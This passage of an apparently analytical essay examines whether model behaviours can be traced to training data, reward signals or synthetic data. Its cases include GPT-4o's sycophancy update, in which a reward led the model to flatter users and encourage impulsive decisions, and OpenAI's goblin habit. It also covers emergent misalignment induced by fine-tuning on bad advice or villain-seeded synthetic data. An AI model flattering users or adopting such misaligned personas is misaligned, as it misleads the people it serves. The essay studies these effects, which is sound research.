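| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by human writers averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12. The differences between models suggest that post-training strongly affects the rate, especially since GPT-5.4 used far fewer dashes than GPT-4.1 from the same company. But the companies may have used different pretraining data, so comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of post-training.

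To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, Freeburg compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model produced 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, and the instruct model produced none. Freeburg interprets the base model's rate as a latent tendency that the training data created and that post-training can strengthen or suppress.

The number is based on four dashes in 8,186 words. If both versions had the same underlying rate, all four would appear in the base model's text about 5 percent of the time. The drop is probably still real, because the Llama instruct models also wrote about 40,000 words without a dash in the main experiment. There are other reasons the comparison doesn't settle the dispute.

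Any model trained on text containing em dashes might occasionally write one, whether the text came from technical websites, old novels or magazine essays. A rate of 0.49 is also well below the average for the human essays, so it doesn't suggest that pretraining made Llama use dashes unusually often. Post-training also lowered Llama's rate, while what needs explaining is the high rate in other models. Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to disprove, since it attributes a high rate to post-training that strengthened the tendency and a low one to post-training that suppressed it.

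A search of a proxy corpus would not settle the question either. A corpus rich in old books would return Victorian novels, and one rich in technical writing would return software documentation. Each would seem to confirm a different account, but only because their builders had included different texts. Markdown's influence is especially hard to trace this way because the em dash is not part of its syntax, so a search for the character would miss the lists and dividing lines that supposedly produced the habit.

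Comparing base and instruct models from a family that uses many dashes would be more informative. Freeburg writes that developers including DeepSeek have not released the base weights needed for this comparison, but DeepSeek has released the base version of V3. If that model rarely used dashes, post-training would be the likely cause of the high rate. If it used them often, researchers would still have to vary the amounts of markdown and old books in pretraining to decide between the other two accounts.

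### Private code

These experiments on books, news and punctuation don't measure the effect of proprietary code. That effect could be large or small, and we can't tell which from the little that developers disclose, such as training on some users' coding sessions. But we can work out what tracing would credit in place of proprietary code if it used a proxy corpus of public repositories.

Suppose a model suggests code that retries a database connection three times. Programmers have published this pattern many times, so a search would return public repositories even if the model had also seen it in a company's private code. The search could attribute the suggestion to the wrong repository, but that error would be mostly harmless if the question is where a model could learn the pattern. Removing the private code from the training data would probably change little.

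Suppose the model calls a function that exists only in one company's internal software. An exact search would find nothing, or only the common fragments around the function's name. A method that ranks documents by gradients would still rank some document first, perhaps a public program that uses a similar function for the same purpose. The model might have learned from that program how such functions usually work, but not this function's name or arguments. In the earlier test of OLMoTrace, renaming variables and functions made the true source harder to find, which suggests that searches for code can go wrong even when the source is in the corpus.

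Coding sessions may also teach a model how to work, for instance to run the tests before editing a file. A search of public repositories might find the right program but no record of those steps. Public discussions of bugs and proposed changes would be closer substitutes for these sessions, since they show some of the reasoning and corrections.

Private code is easier to test than a famous novel in one respect, because there are usually no public copies that could explain what a model recalls. A company could run the 50-token test on its own unpublished code. But programs contain a lot of standard text that a capable model can predict without having seen the file, so the threshold that works for novels could produce many false alarms. The company would need to compare the results with similar code written after the model's training ended, and focus on details a model is unlikely to guess,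 such as internal names and unusual constants. Even a clear match would not show whether the model's developer had bought the code or collected it from an employee's coding session.

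## Human preference data and reward signals

A researcher who obtained a developer's private copies of books and code could search them for the words a model produced. Preference data would help much less, because a rater's choice between two answers changes the model's behavior but contains no words to search for.

### How small preferences become large changes

Suppose a model writes two summaries of an article, one with the word "nuanced" and one without, and a rater picks the first. Training then makes the first summary more likely and the second less likely. If the rater had picked the second, training would have had the opposite effect. A search of the preference data for "nuanced" would return the same summary in both cases.

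*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports training versions of Qwen and Llama on human-written answers from online forums, weighting the answers to each question either equally or by how much people preferred them. Giving preferred answers more weight moved the models toward that kind of answer, and giving them less weight moved the models away from it. Both made the models worse at predicting the full range of human answers than equal weighting did. Because every version was trained on the same answers, even someone with the complete training set couldn't explain the differences by searching its text.

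Preference training usually raises the reward of a model's answers while penalizing the model for moving far from its starting point. In the ideal case, this changes the probability of an answer *y* to

$$
\pi_{\text{new}}(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}
$$

where π_old(*y*) stands for its probability before training, *r*(*y*) for its reward, and β for the strength of the penalty. *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

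When developers fit a reward to human comparisons, they commonly treat the difference in reward between two answers as the log odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If raters choose an answer 52.4 percent of the time, the difference is ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. Training then multiplies the model's odds of writing that answer instead of the other by *e* to the power 0.096/β. The odds increase by a factor of 2.6 when β is 0.1, and by a factor of about 120 when β is 0.02. Real training only approximates this result, and the formula applies to whole answers, so it doesn't predict how often a single word will appear. But it shows that a preference raters would hardly notice can greatly change a model's writing.

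Training can pick up such a slight preference only from many comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the standard error in how often raters choose the preferred response is about five percentage points, twice the size of the preference. With 10,000, it is half a point.

Reinforcement learning can also magnify small differences. A common method has the model write several answers to the same prompt, then divides each answer's distance from the average score by the spread of the scores. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but the reward gives one of them an extra 0.01 for a playful word. That answer is then about two and a half standard deviations above the average, the same as if the bonus were 1. Differences in quality normally outweigh such a small bonus, but if they are unrelated to the word, they average out over many prompts and the effect of the bonus remains.

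*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used this method to test whether scores alone can pass on a preference. Small Llama and Qwen models wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model scored the lists. Kim and Choi had given the judge a favorite animal, for example with an instruction saying that it loved elephants. The models writing the lists never saw the instruction or any text from the judge.

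In 17 of 48 settings, including some that used only numbers, a model's preferences shifted detectably toward the animal its judge favored, compared with a model whose judge favored a different animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by several percent. The effect disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the difference between the two judges' scores. They detected no transfer from judges in the other model family, so human raters probably can't pass on their tastes through meaningless lists, though raters can still directly favor words they see.

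### Two studies of "delve"

In two studies, Juzek and Ward tried to find out why language models overuse words like "delve." For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, published in January 2025, they identified 21 words that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason, and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more often than human authors did. They then looked for public text that used the words as often as ChatGPT, but ChatGPT used them far more often than they appeared in scientific abstracts, a collection of mostly news text, or Wikipedia's articles and discussion pages.

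Juzek and Ward also tested a popular theory that "delve" came from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria. They found no variety of English in which the 21 words were especially common. The test was weak because most of the samples contained only about a million words. A word as rare as "delve" was in older abstracts would appear about once in a sample that size.

Juzek and Ward found no evidence that training text explains the overuse, but they searched public collections in place of ChatGPT's training data, which they didn't have. They also could not check OpenAI's fine-tuning demonstrations, which they list as a possible cause. They still suspect that training data has some influence.

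Two further tests were inconclusive. Llama 2's chat version had lower uncertainty on abstracts than its base version, and the difference was larger for abstracts ChatGPT had written. This suggests that some part of post-training moved Llama toward ChatGPT's style, but doesn't show which part. Juzek and Ward also asked participants in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words, and found no significant preference overall. Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT.

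The August 2025 study is the comparison of Llama's base and instruct versions described earlier. Juzek and Ward used 9,853 abstracts and obtained more than two million words from each version. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the instruct model's, or from one or two uses to about a hundred. The ratio is unreliable because the base model rarely used the word, but the increase is clear. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 per million. Of the 814 words that the instruct model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the human authors' continuations.

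To test whether people prefer such words, Juzek and Ward had the instruct model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded versions containing notorious words such as "delve", and chose 30 pairs in which one version contained far more of the other favored words. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, because companies often hire raters in the Global South. They excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining 4,039 ratings showed the slight preference of 52.4 to 47.6 percent.

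That result is less secure than it looks, because the main test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant rated many pairs and about 135 people rated each pair. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that accounts for these repeated ratings, but the significance test they report for it compares the average with zero instead of 50 percent. Measured against 50 percent, the preference is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance, and a gap that large would arise by luck roughly one time in eight.

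However, participants chose the richer version only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 percent for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out, as "delve" had, but they noticed the pattern only afterward. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence that raters caused the rise of "nuanced", the word with the largest increase.

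Later work extended the Llama comparison to more models but didn't remove its main confound, which is that instruct models also go through other kinds of post-training. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, found overused words such as "additionally" and "strategy" across six model families. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, compared human text with text from base and instruct models to produce a score for the effect of preference training, but the score can't separate the effect of preferences from that of demonstrations.

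### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI had the evidence that Juzek and Ward lacked, including its own reward signals. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The company didn't consider this alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became even more common.

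The investigation then turned to the optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the world's strangeness. It accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions alone could have caused some of this, since a model told to be playful may well mention goblins more often.

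To look for another cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. The reward it had designed for the personality favored answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the advantage, so outsiders can't judge how strongly the reward encouraged these words.

The reward applied only when the "Nerdy" instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI suggested that reused answers entrenched the habit. Consistent with this, a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

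OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from training data. Mentions of creatures fell, but that is weak evidence about the reward, because the personality produced two-thirds of the mentions and retiring it would have reduced them without any retraining. GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the habit had spread beyond that personality. It started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had the "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the mentions. The company did not report training a second model without the reward, which would have been the most direct test.

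An outsider who searched Dolma 3 for the word "goblin" would probably have found only fantasy fiction and game guides. Using gradients to rank documents by their influence on an answer that called a software bug a gremlin might have done better and found programmers making the same joke, since engineers have long blamed faults on gremlins. Those pages would be a reasonable guess at where the model learned the metaphor, but they had been public for years, so they could not explain why the word became so much more common with one release.

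A crawl from 2026 could also contain complaints about ChatGPT's goblins and OpenAI's own article about them. These might rank highly because they mention both goblins and ChatGPT, although people wrote them after the habit had appeared. A search of OpenAI's fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 would have found real training examples, but not the reward that made them so common.

### The sycophancy update

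OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an earlier case in which reward signals changed a model's character. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary reward favors a frank answer, users favor a flattering one, and user feedback makes up 30 percent of the total reward. The flattering answer could then score slightly higher overall.

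| Answer | Primary reward | User feedback | Total, primary reward only | Total, 30% user feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Both answers and their scores stay the same, and only the weights change. A search of public text for the flattering answer would find the same encouraging self-help articles and gushing reviews whichever weights OpenAI used.

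OpenAI presents this explanation as an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including fresher data and changes to memory, so new text may also have contributed. OpenAI did not report how much each change contributed. Its tests with users had been positive, but some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. People who liked the new answers in a test could also have liked similar answers in the training data.

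Outsiders can study the origins of sycophancy more closely in open models. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares when a finished model gives in to an opposing opinion with when it did so at earlier points in its training. The similarity between these patterns was below 0.10 in 403 of 405 comparisons with pretraining checkpoints. For Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another open model family, it was 0.39 to 0.89 after training on demonstrations and 0.78 to 0.97 after preference training. The overall amount of sycophancy could go up or down. There were exceptions to this timeline, such as the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, in which most of the pattern formed during the final reinforcement learning. For these models, a search of pretraining data would miss the stages that determined when they gave in.

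### Writing style through the stages of training

Comparing checkpoints from several training stages can separate the effects of demonstrations from those of preference data, which comparing only base and instruct models can't do. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 finished models to name one item from each of many categories. Oak made up 95 percent of the answers for a tree, and "serendipity" made up 46 percent when Parikh asked the models simply to pick a word. Parikh then asked the same questions of open models at successive stages of training.

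Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, through the same training stages. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. They then measured the surprisal of each token under the other family's base model, where lower surprisal means more predictable writing.

| What the studies measured | Base | After demonstrations | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
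|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B, share of answers matching the most common one | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Tülu 3 8B, same measure | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, "serendipity" when asked to pick a word | 0% | 14% | 7% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 stories, change in surprise from base | – | −9.2% | −7.0% | −7.7% |
| Zephyr stories, change in surprise from base | – | −24.9% | −24.0% | No such stage |

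The largest change on every measure in the table came with the demonstrations. Part of the change in one-word answers probably comes from the model learning to answer questions, because base models only continue text. The stories avoid some of this problem because every version of the model wrote them as continuations of the same kind of prompt.

Preference training still had effects that the outside reader missed. Nik Khah and Bahreini also measured how much more familiar the stories were to a family's own finished model than to its base model. For OLMo 2's stories, this difference grew steadily from the base model to training on demonstrations to preference training. Much of the later change was specific to the family. The preference stage may therefore have little effect on whether writing sounds conventional in general and more on whether it sounds like a particular assistant.

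*Value Drifts* (2025) similarly found that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models generally acquire their values during fine-tuning on demonstrations, before training on preference data. These results weaken the case for attributing every difference between a base and an instruct model to raters. They are less useful for tracing a behavior to web pages, because web crawls usually lack the demonstrations too.

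*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found more evidence for preferences by studying the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used the pattern 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a sample of human writing. Just over half of the classified uses were correct but unnecessary. In commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title, for example, a model wrote that the title was not because Messi had finally won, although nobody had suggested it was.

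In all five open model families tested, the pattern became more common after training on demonstrations, and it increased again after preference training in the two families for which that checkpoint was available. In the public preference data for those families, preferred answers were more likely than rejected ones to contain the pattern, by 14.7 percent in Tülu 3's data and 26.5 percent in OLMo 2's. Three of five reward models also tended to favor the pattern over a reordered version of the same sentence. An AI judge preferred the Messi sentence despite calling it "slightly odd logically".

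An ordinary search of this preference data would return both preferred and rejected answers, so finding the difference in how often they use the pattern requires comparing the two groups. Peng and colleagues caution that they did not retrain a model with the pattern balanced between the groups, so they can't say how much the data contributed. Most of the open models also used the pattern less often than people did, even after post-training, so the study doesn't show how the commercial models came to use it so much.

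Preference training in open models is also an imperfect guide to what human raters do. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) counts about 260,000 preference pairs for the seven-billion-parameter instruct version of Olmo 3, including some that a GPT model judged. If model judges came to favor the predictable style that training gives a model, using them to choose answers could reinforce that style. Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign of this. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point, though they could not rule out growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to the length and order of the stories.

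### Whether rewards only select what text taught

Defenders of proxy corpora can reply that a reward only favors answers the model already writes, which it learned from text, and doesn't teach it any words. The formula for preference training supports this, since an answer with zero probability beforehand still has zero probability afterward. On this view, a search for "goblin" or "delve" finds the right kind of source, and the reward merely selects from what the model learned there.

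Parikh's results support the argument about origin. For each category, Parikh took about six of the finished models' most common answers and checked how base models ranked those answers. The base models already put the overall favorite first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. Training on demonstrations did not raise that share. The models had therefore learned many of the favored answers in pretraining, and a web crawl may be a reasonable guide to pretraining data.

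The same study shows why this doesn't explain the rate. The most common answer was also the most common word in general text in only 14 of 96 categories. If models had chosen among their answers in proportion to how often each word appears in text, the favorites would have averaged 12 percent of the answers, but they averaged 63 percent. "Serendipity" appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million demonstrations behind Olmo 3.1 32B, yet it was the model's top answer after training on them. A search would find those 395 examples but wouldn't explain why the model favored this rare word over so many others.

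*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) argues that ordinary text can also account for much of the rate. People mostly ask chatbots for explanations, so models draw on the formal part of their training text, where headings and stock phrases are common. Across four pairs of base and instruct models, the two types did not differ significantly in how far their style departed from a public corpus. A base model, Llama 3.1 8B, used "delve into" the most relative to that corpus.

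This evidence is weaker than it appears. Three of the four instruct models departed further from the corpus than their base models did, one 13 times as far, and the difference was not statistically significant mainly because a few features varied enormously. Mahapatra also used a public corpus in place of Llama's undisclosed training data, so the base model might have overused "delve into", or its real data might have contained the phrase more often than the public corpus did, perhaps because some of it came from ChatGPT. Context can't fully explain the rise of "nuanced", since both versions of Llama continued the same abstracts and the instruct version used the word far more than the human authors did.

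Selection can also produce answers that the original model would almost never have written, though they may be made of familiar words. If a model gives an answer once in a million attempts, doubling its probability 15 times would raise it to about 3 percent. Sycophancy in open models seems to have a similar history. The pretrained models could already agree with people, but their pattern of giving in was almost nothing like that of the finished models.

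The defenders are therefore mostly right about where single words and familiar metaphors come from, but wrong if they extend the claim to how often the model uses them. This difference matters when trying to change the behavior. A developer who trusted a proxy search might have removed fantasy fiction from the pretraining data to get rid of the goblins, but the reward for playful answers would have remained, and the model could have earned it by mentioning raccoons instead.

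## Synthetic data written from public text

A reward leaves no text to search for, but much synthetic data is written from public documents. A search may return the original document instead of the rewritten version used in training. Whether the trained model's behavior should be attributed to the original depends on how much of the effect came from that document and how much from the model that rewrote it.

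Knowing which page a synthetic document came from doesn't show how much that page affected the model trained on the document. The generating model might have written something just as effective from a different page, in which case the original page hardly mattered. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), on synthetic speech data, separates how a system generated an item from how the item affected the model trained on it. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), on models that make predictions from tables of data, likewise separates an item's origin from its measured effect.

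A fair test therefore keeps the generating model and its instructions the same and changes only the seeds:

$$
\text{credit due to the seeds}=f\bigl(\theta_{G(S)}\bigr)-f\bigl(\theta_{G(S')}\bigr)
$$

Here *G*(*S*) is the text a model generates from the seeds *S*, and *S*′ is a random set of other seeds. θ stands for the weights after training on the generated text, and *f* is how often the trained model shows the behavior. Any effect that remains with random seeds comes from the generating model, its instructions and the format.

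### What the seed supplies and what the model adds

In rephrasing, a model rewrites a whole page, usually in clearer or more formal English. The subject and facts come from the page, while the model determines the wording and what is left out. Ordinary prompting can lose much of the original content. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) trained a small rephraser with rewards for staying close to the original in meaning, structure and length. It omitted up to 92 percent fewer of the original's key points than methods that rely on prompting alone.

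When a model writes textbooks on listed subjects, its only seed may be a keyword. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) sampled keywords from Common Crawl and had a model write chapters about them, averaging about 450 tokens each. The explanations, examples and any mistakes came from what that model already knew, so crediting them to the page that contained the keyword would make little sense.

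Turning documents into questions and answers falls in between. The page supplies most of the facts, but the model selects which ones to cover, writes the questions and answers, and may add facts that aren't on the page. The same approach can produce tutorials, tables or math problems, though a math problem may take only a setting and a few numbers from the page.

| Method | From the seed | From the generating model | What a search of public text finds |
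|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Subject, facts, much of the order | Wording, omissions, sometimes layout | The right page in different words |
| Textbooks on listed subjects | A topic or keyword | Facts, explanations, examples, mistakes | Other pages on the subject |
| Questions and answers | Subject and most facts | Questions, format, some extra knowledge | A page with the answer but without the exchange |

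The generating model can also add patterns to the text that don't come from the seeds. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) examined 10,000 math problems that a small Qwen 3 model had written from web pages, and 7,619 of them began with "Problem:". A model trained on these problems could easily learn that opening, and it would be a mistake to trace it to the seeds even if the proxy corpus contained every seed.

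Tracing such habits to the generating model is also difficult once someone has edited the text. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, identified the source of generated passages about financial risk with 98.7 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 53.1 percent after paraphrasing and to 29.0 percent after a change of style.

### Rewritten and original text at equal size

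If rewriting changed only the wording, a model trained on rewritten pages should perform about as well as one trained on the originals. Niklaus and colleagues tested this with models of 1.2 billion weights, each trained on 21 billion tokens. A classifier had rated the web pages as highly educational, and the seeds for the rewrites came from the same collection.

| Training text | Average score on 12 tests |
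|---|---|
| Web pages only | 11.82 |
| Half web pages, half Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| Half web pages, half tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half web pages, half math problems | 15.31 |
| Tutorials only | 12.32 |

The choice of instructions had a larger effect than the choice of seeds. With the same seeds, the score ranged from 11.81 to 15.31, depending on the instructions for rewriting them. With the tutorial instructions and the same web pages in the other half, the score ranged only from 12.99 to 14.77 across collections of seeds. The comparison is a little uneven, since the researchers tried twelve sets of instructions but only four collections. It also concerns average ability, whereas a model can learn an obscure date from a tutorial only if the seed or the generating model supplied it.

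The effect of rewriting varied by test. With a better generating model, turning pages into tables with questions raised a reading-comprehension score by 18.72 points over the best web corpus, but lowered the score on a test of everyday common sense from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues warn that some of the improvement may come from training text that resembles the tests. For tracing, this means that a model's skill at answering questions about a passage could come more from the rewriting than from the content of the original pages.

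Rewriting helped less when Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict human-written text. Models trained only on rephrased pages did no better than models trained on unfiltered Common Crawl, and models trained only on synthetic textbooks did clearly worse. Models trained on one part rephrased text and two parts web text did much better. At larger data budgets, they reached the same accuracy five to ten times as fast as models trained on web text alone. The original pages therefore contributed something the rewritten versions lacked.

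However, corpora of the same size may contain different knowledge. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI compared training twice on half of a 20-billion-token collection with training once on that half plus continuations written by a model. The continuations raised average accuracy from 45.5 to 46.2 percent, the same as training on the full collection. DatologyAI notes that the model that wrote them had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added knowledge from that training. A proxy corpus could therefore contain all the text that the model continued and still lack that knowledge.

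There is also evidence that the seed's content matters. Yu and Xiong trained small models on equal amounts of text, half original and half rephrased. When they removed the rephraser's rewards for staying close to the original and kept only its reward for quality, about four-fifths of the gain from rephrasing disappeared. This doesn't isolate the seed's contribution, because without those rewards the rephraser may also learn to write worse text that gets high quality scores.

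### Stories of villains

The most direct test of crediting the seed text is Vetter and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that can follow narrow fine-tuning. They focused on persona features, each of which corresponds to a type of character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that increased misalignment when turned up and suppressed it when turned down.

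Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B on subtly bad medical, legal or security advice made 17 to 35 percent of the models' answers misaligned. They asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had an AI judge score the answers. A harmful answer counted only if it was also reasonably coherent.

They looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice than after training on good advice, then kept the 23 that could cause misalignment when turned up. Features picked at random from the same pool almost never caused it. Each of the 23 features had its own ranking of the million Dolma 3 pages.

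The top-ranked pages about villains, domination and manipulation were mainly blogs, opinion posts and fan pages about fictional characters. They also included some pages that weren't villainous, such as first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who described the harm they did as self-defense. Features linked to sarcasm picked out mocking prose on many subjects, so the researchers suggest that some misalignment may come from a writing style found across the web.

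Training a model on the thousand top pages for a feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. To test whether the model's behavior would also change, Vetter and colleagues made two kinds of training data from the pages for selected features. For the first, they paired each human-written document with a suitable question and had a model remove web clutter while preserving content and tone. For the second, a model wrote a new question and answer, using the document only as a seed. They also made versions from randomly chosen pages. The table compares results for the two Gemma models with the same training settings and 1,000 examples.

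| Training data | Gemma 3 27B, misaligned | Gemma 3 27B, incoherent | Gemma 2 9B, misaligned | Gemma 2 9B, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human documents, high-ranking | 4.58% | 32.08% | 2.29% | 73.33% |
| Human documents, random | 1.67% | 37.08% | 3.75% | 66.25% |
| Synthetic pairs, high-ranking seeds | 10.42% | 9.58% | 6.25% | 16.25% |
| Synthetic pairs, random seeds | 3.96% | 8.75% | 3.75% | 9.17% |

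Gemma 3's 4.58 percent was the highest misalignment rate any model reached with reformatted human documents, and nearly a third of its answers were incoherent. The synthetic pairs more than doubled that rate and left the model far more coherent. Bad advice still had a much stronger effect, making 25 to 35 percent of Gemma 3's answers misaligned.

The random seeds provide a baseline for measuring how much the content of the pages matters. For Gemma 3, synthetic pairs written from random seeds produced 3.96 percent misaligned answers, and choosing high-ranking seeds added 6.46 points, or about 60 percent of the total. For Gemma 2, that choice accounts for 40 percent. Vetter and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the content of the pages, which is true of Gemma 3 but not of Gemma 2 in this comparison.

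Across four pooled matched comparisons, two for each Gemma model, 50 of 960 answers were misaligned with high-ranking seeds and 45 of 1,920 with random ones. The odds of a misaligned answer were 2.32 times as high with high-ranking seeds (95 percent confidence interval 1.53 to 3.51). Misaligned answers were more common with high-ranking seeds in all four comparisons, but only the Gemma 3 comparison in the table was significant by itself. As the researchers acknowledge, the confidence interval is too narrow because the answers came from a few models, each trained once and asked the same eight questions.

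The public content therefore mattered, but the test doesn't show that the feature ranking identified it. Before making the pairs, Vetter and colleagues had language models score the high-ranking documents for quality and for how much they normalized harmful behavior, and kept the best candidates. They describe no such screening for the random pages. Screening alone might have found equally effective seeds, so a fairer control would have used random pages selected in the same way.

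The seeds also worked in a model that wasn't used to rank them. Gemma 2 reached 10.83 percent with pairs based on Gemma 3's pages, compared with at most 7.08 percent with pairs based on its own. This makes the finding about content more general but weakens any inference about one model's history, because if a page affects two models about equally, its effect is not evidence of which model, if either, learned a persona from it.

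### Format or phrasing

Villainous content alone was not enough, and the experiment doesn't show what the synthetic pairs added. Each synthetic answer responds directly to a question, and a model wrote every word, so the pairs differ from the human documents in both format and phrasing. The reformatted documents also came with questions, so the presence of a question can't explain the gap. But a blog post with its clutter removed still doesn't read much like an assistant's answer.

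*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the format of training data matters. The researchers rewrote harmful training examples in another format while keeping the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer code, and misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent. Models had written the original examples, so a lack of model phrasing in the originals can't explain the drop.

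Phrasing seems to affect whether a model stays coherent. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written wrong answers and insecure code. Once they excluded models that had become incoherent, less than 1 percent of answers were misaligned. When they had a model minimally reword four human-written datasets, both incoherence and misalignment fell. The misalignment in this case seemed to be a by-product of garbled output. Wording produced by a model could explain why the synthetic pairs kept Gemma coherent, but it can't explain why pairs based on villains did more harm than pairs based on random pages.

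Vetter and colleagues suggest having people write questions and answers from the same pages. If those pairs worked as well as the synthetic ones, format would be the likely cause, and public advice forums might be a reasonable substitute for the missing data. If they failed, the effect would depend on model-written text, which a search limited to human writing would miss.

Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that bad advice switches on a general evil persona. In Olmo, the internal directions associated with misalignment were similar after training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but unrelated after training on bad medical advice and on insecure code (−0.04). If they are right, stories about villains may help explain one kind of misalignment but not another. Good evidence still supports the persona account in some cases. Turning down the strongest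 feature in a Gemma 3 model trained on bad medical advice reduced misaligned answers from 35 to about 5 percent.

### Why fine-tuning is not a test of pretraining

Vetter and colleagues wanted to know where persona features come from, but their training experiments began with finished models that already had those features. The experiments can show whether a thousand documents bring out a behavior in such a model, but not whether the persona would have formed if similar pages had been missing from pretraining.

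A model that has read many stories about villains may have little left to learn from another thousand. Such stories could therefore have had a large effect in pretraining even though adding more later did not change the model's behavior. A direct test would add or remove them before the persona forms, but Vetter and colleagues could not afford one.

*Alignment Pretraining* reports a related experiment on writing about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of characters such as Hal, reduced this to 31 percent. Public text can therefore shape such choices during pretraining. However, the filter removed more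 than 9 percent of the documents, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. Choosing between two listed actions is also a different test from answering open-ended questions.

The same researchers also added synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the training data. They started from public writing on AI safety, had a model turn it into 2,671 scenarios, and had several models write thousands of documents about each one. They made one set of documents in which the AI behaved well and another in which it behaved badly. Adding the documents with good behavior lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent, while adding those with bad behavior raised it to 51 percent. On scenarios not covered by the synthetic documents, the good behavior set still had a large effect, but the bad behavior set had none.

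Both sets were based on the same public essays and podcasts. Tracing either model's choices to those sources would correctly identify where the scenarios came from, but it would not explain the difference between 9 and 51 percent, which came from the instructions given to the models that wrote the documents.

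## Training on the outputs of other models

The synthetic stories about AI were based on public essays, so tracing behavior to those essays was partly right. When a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers, there may be no such source document, because the developer supplied only the questions and the teacher wrote the answers. A search of a proxy corpus then has no original to find and returns other public text on the subject.

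### What a student takes from its teacher

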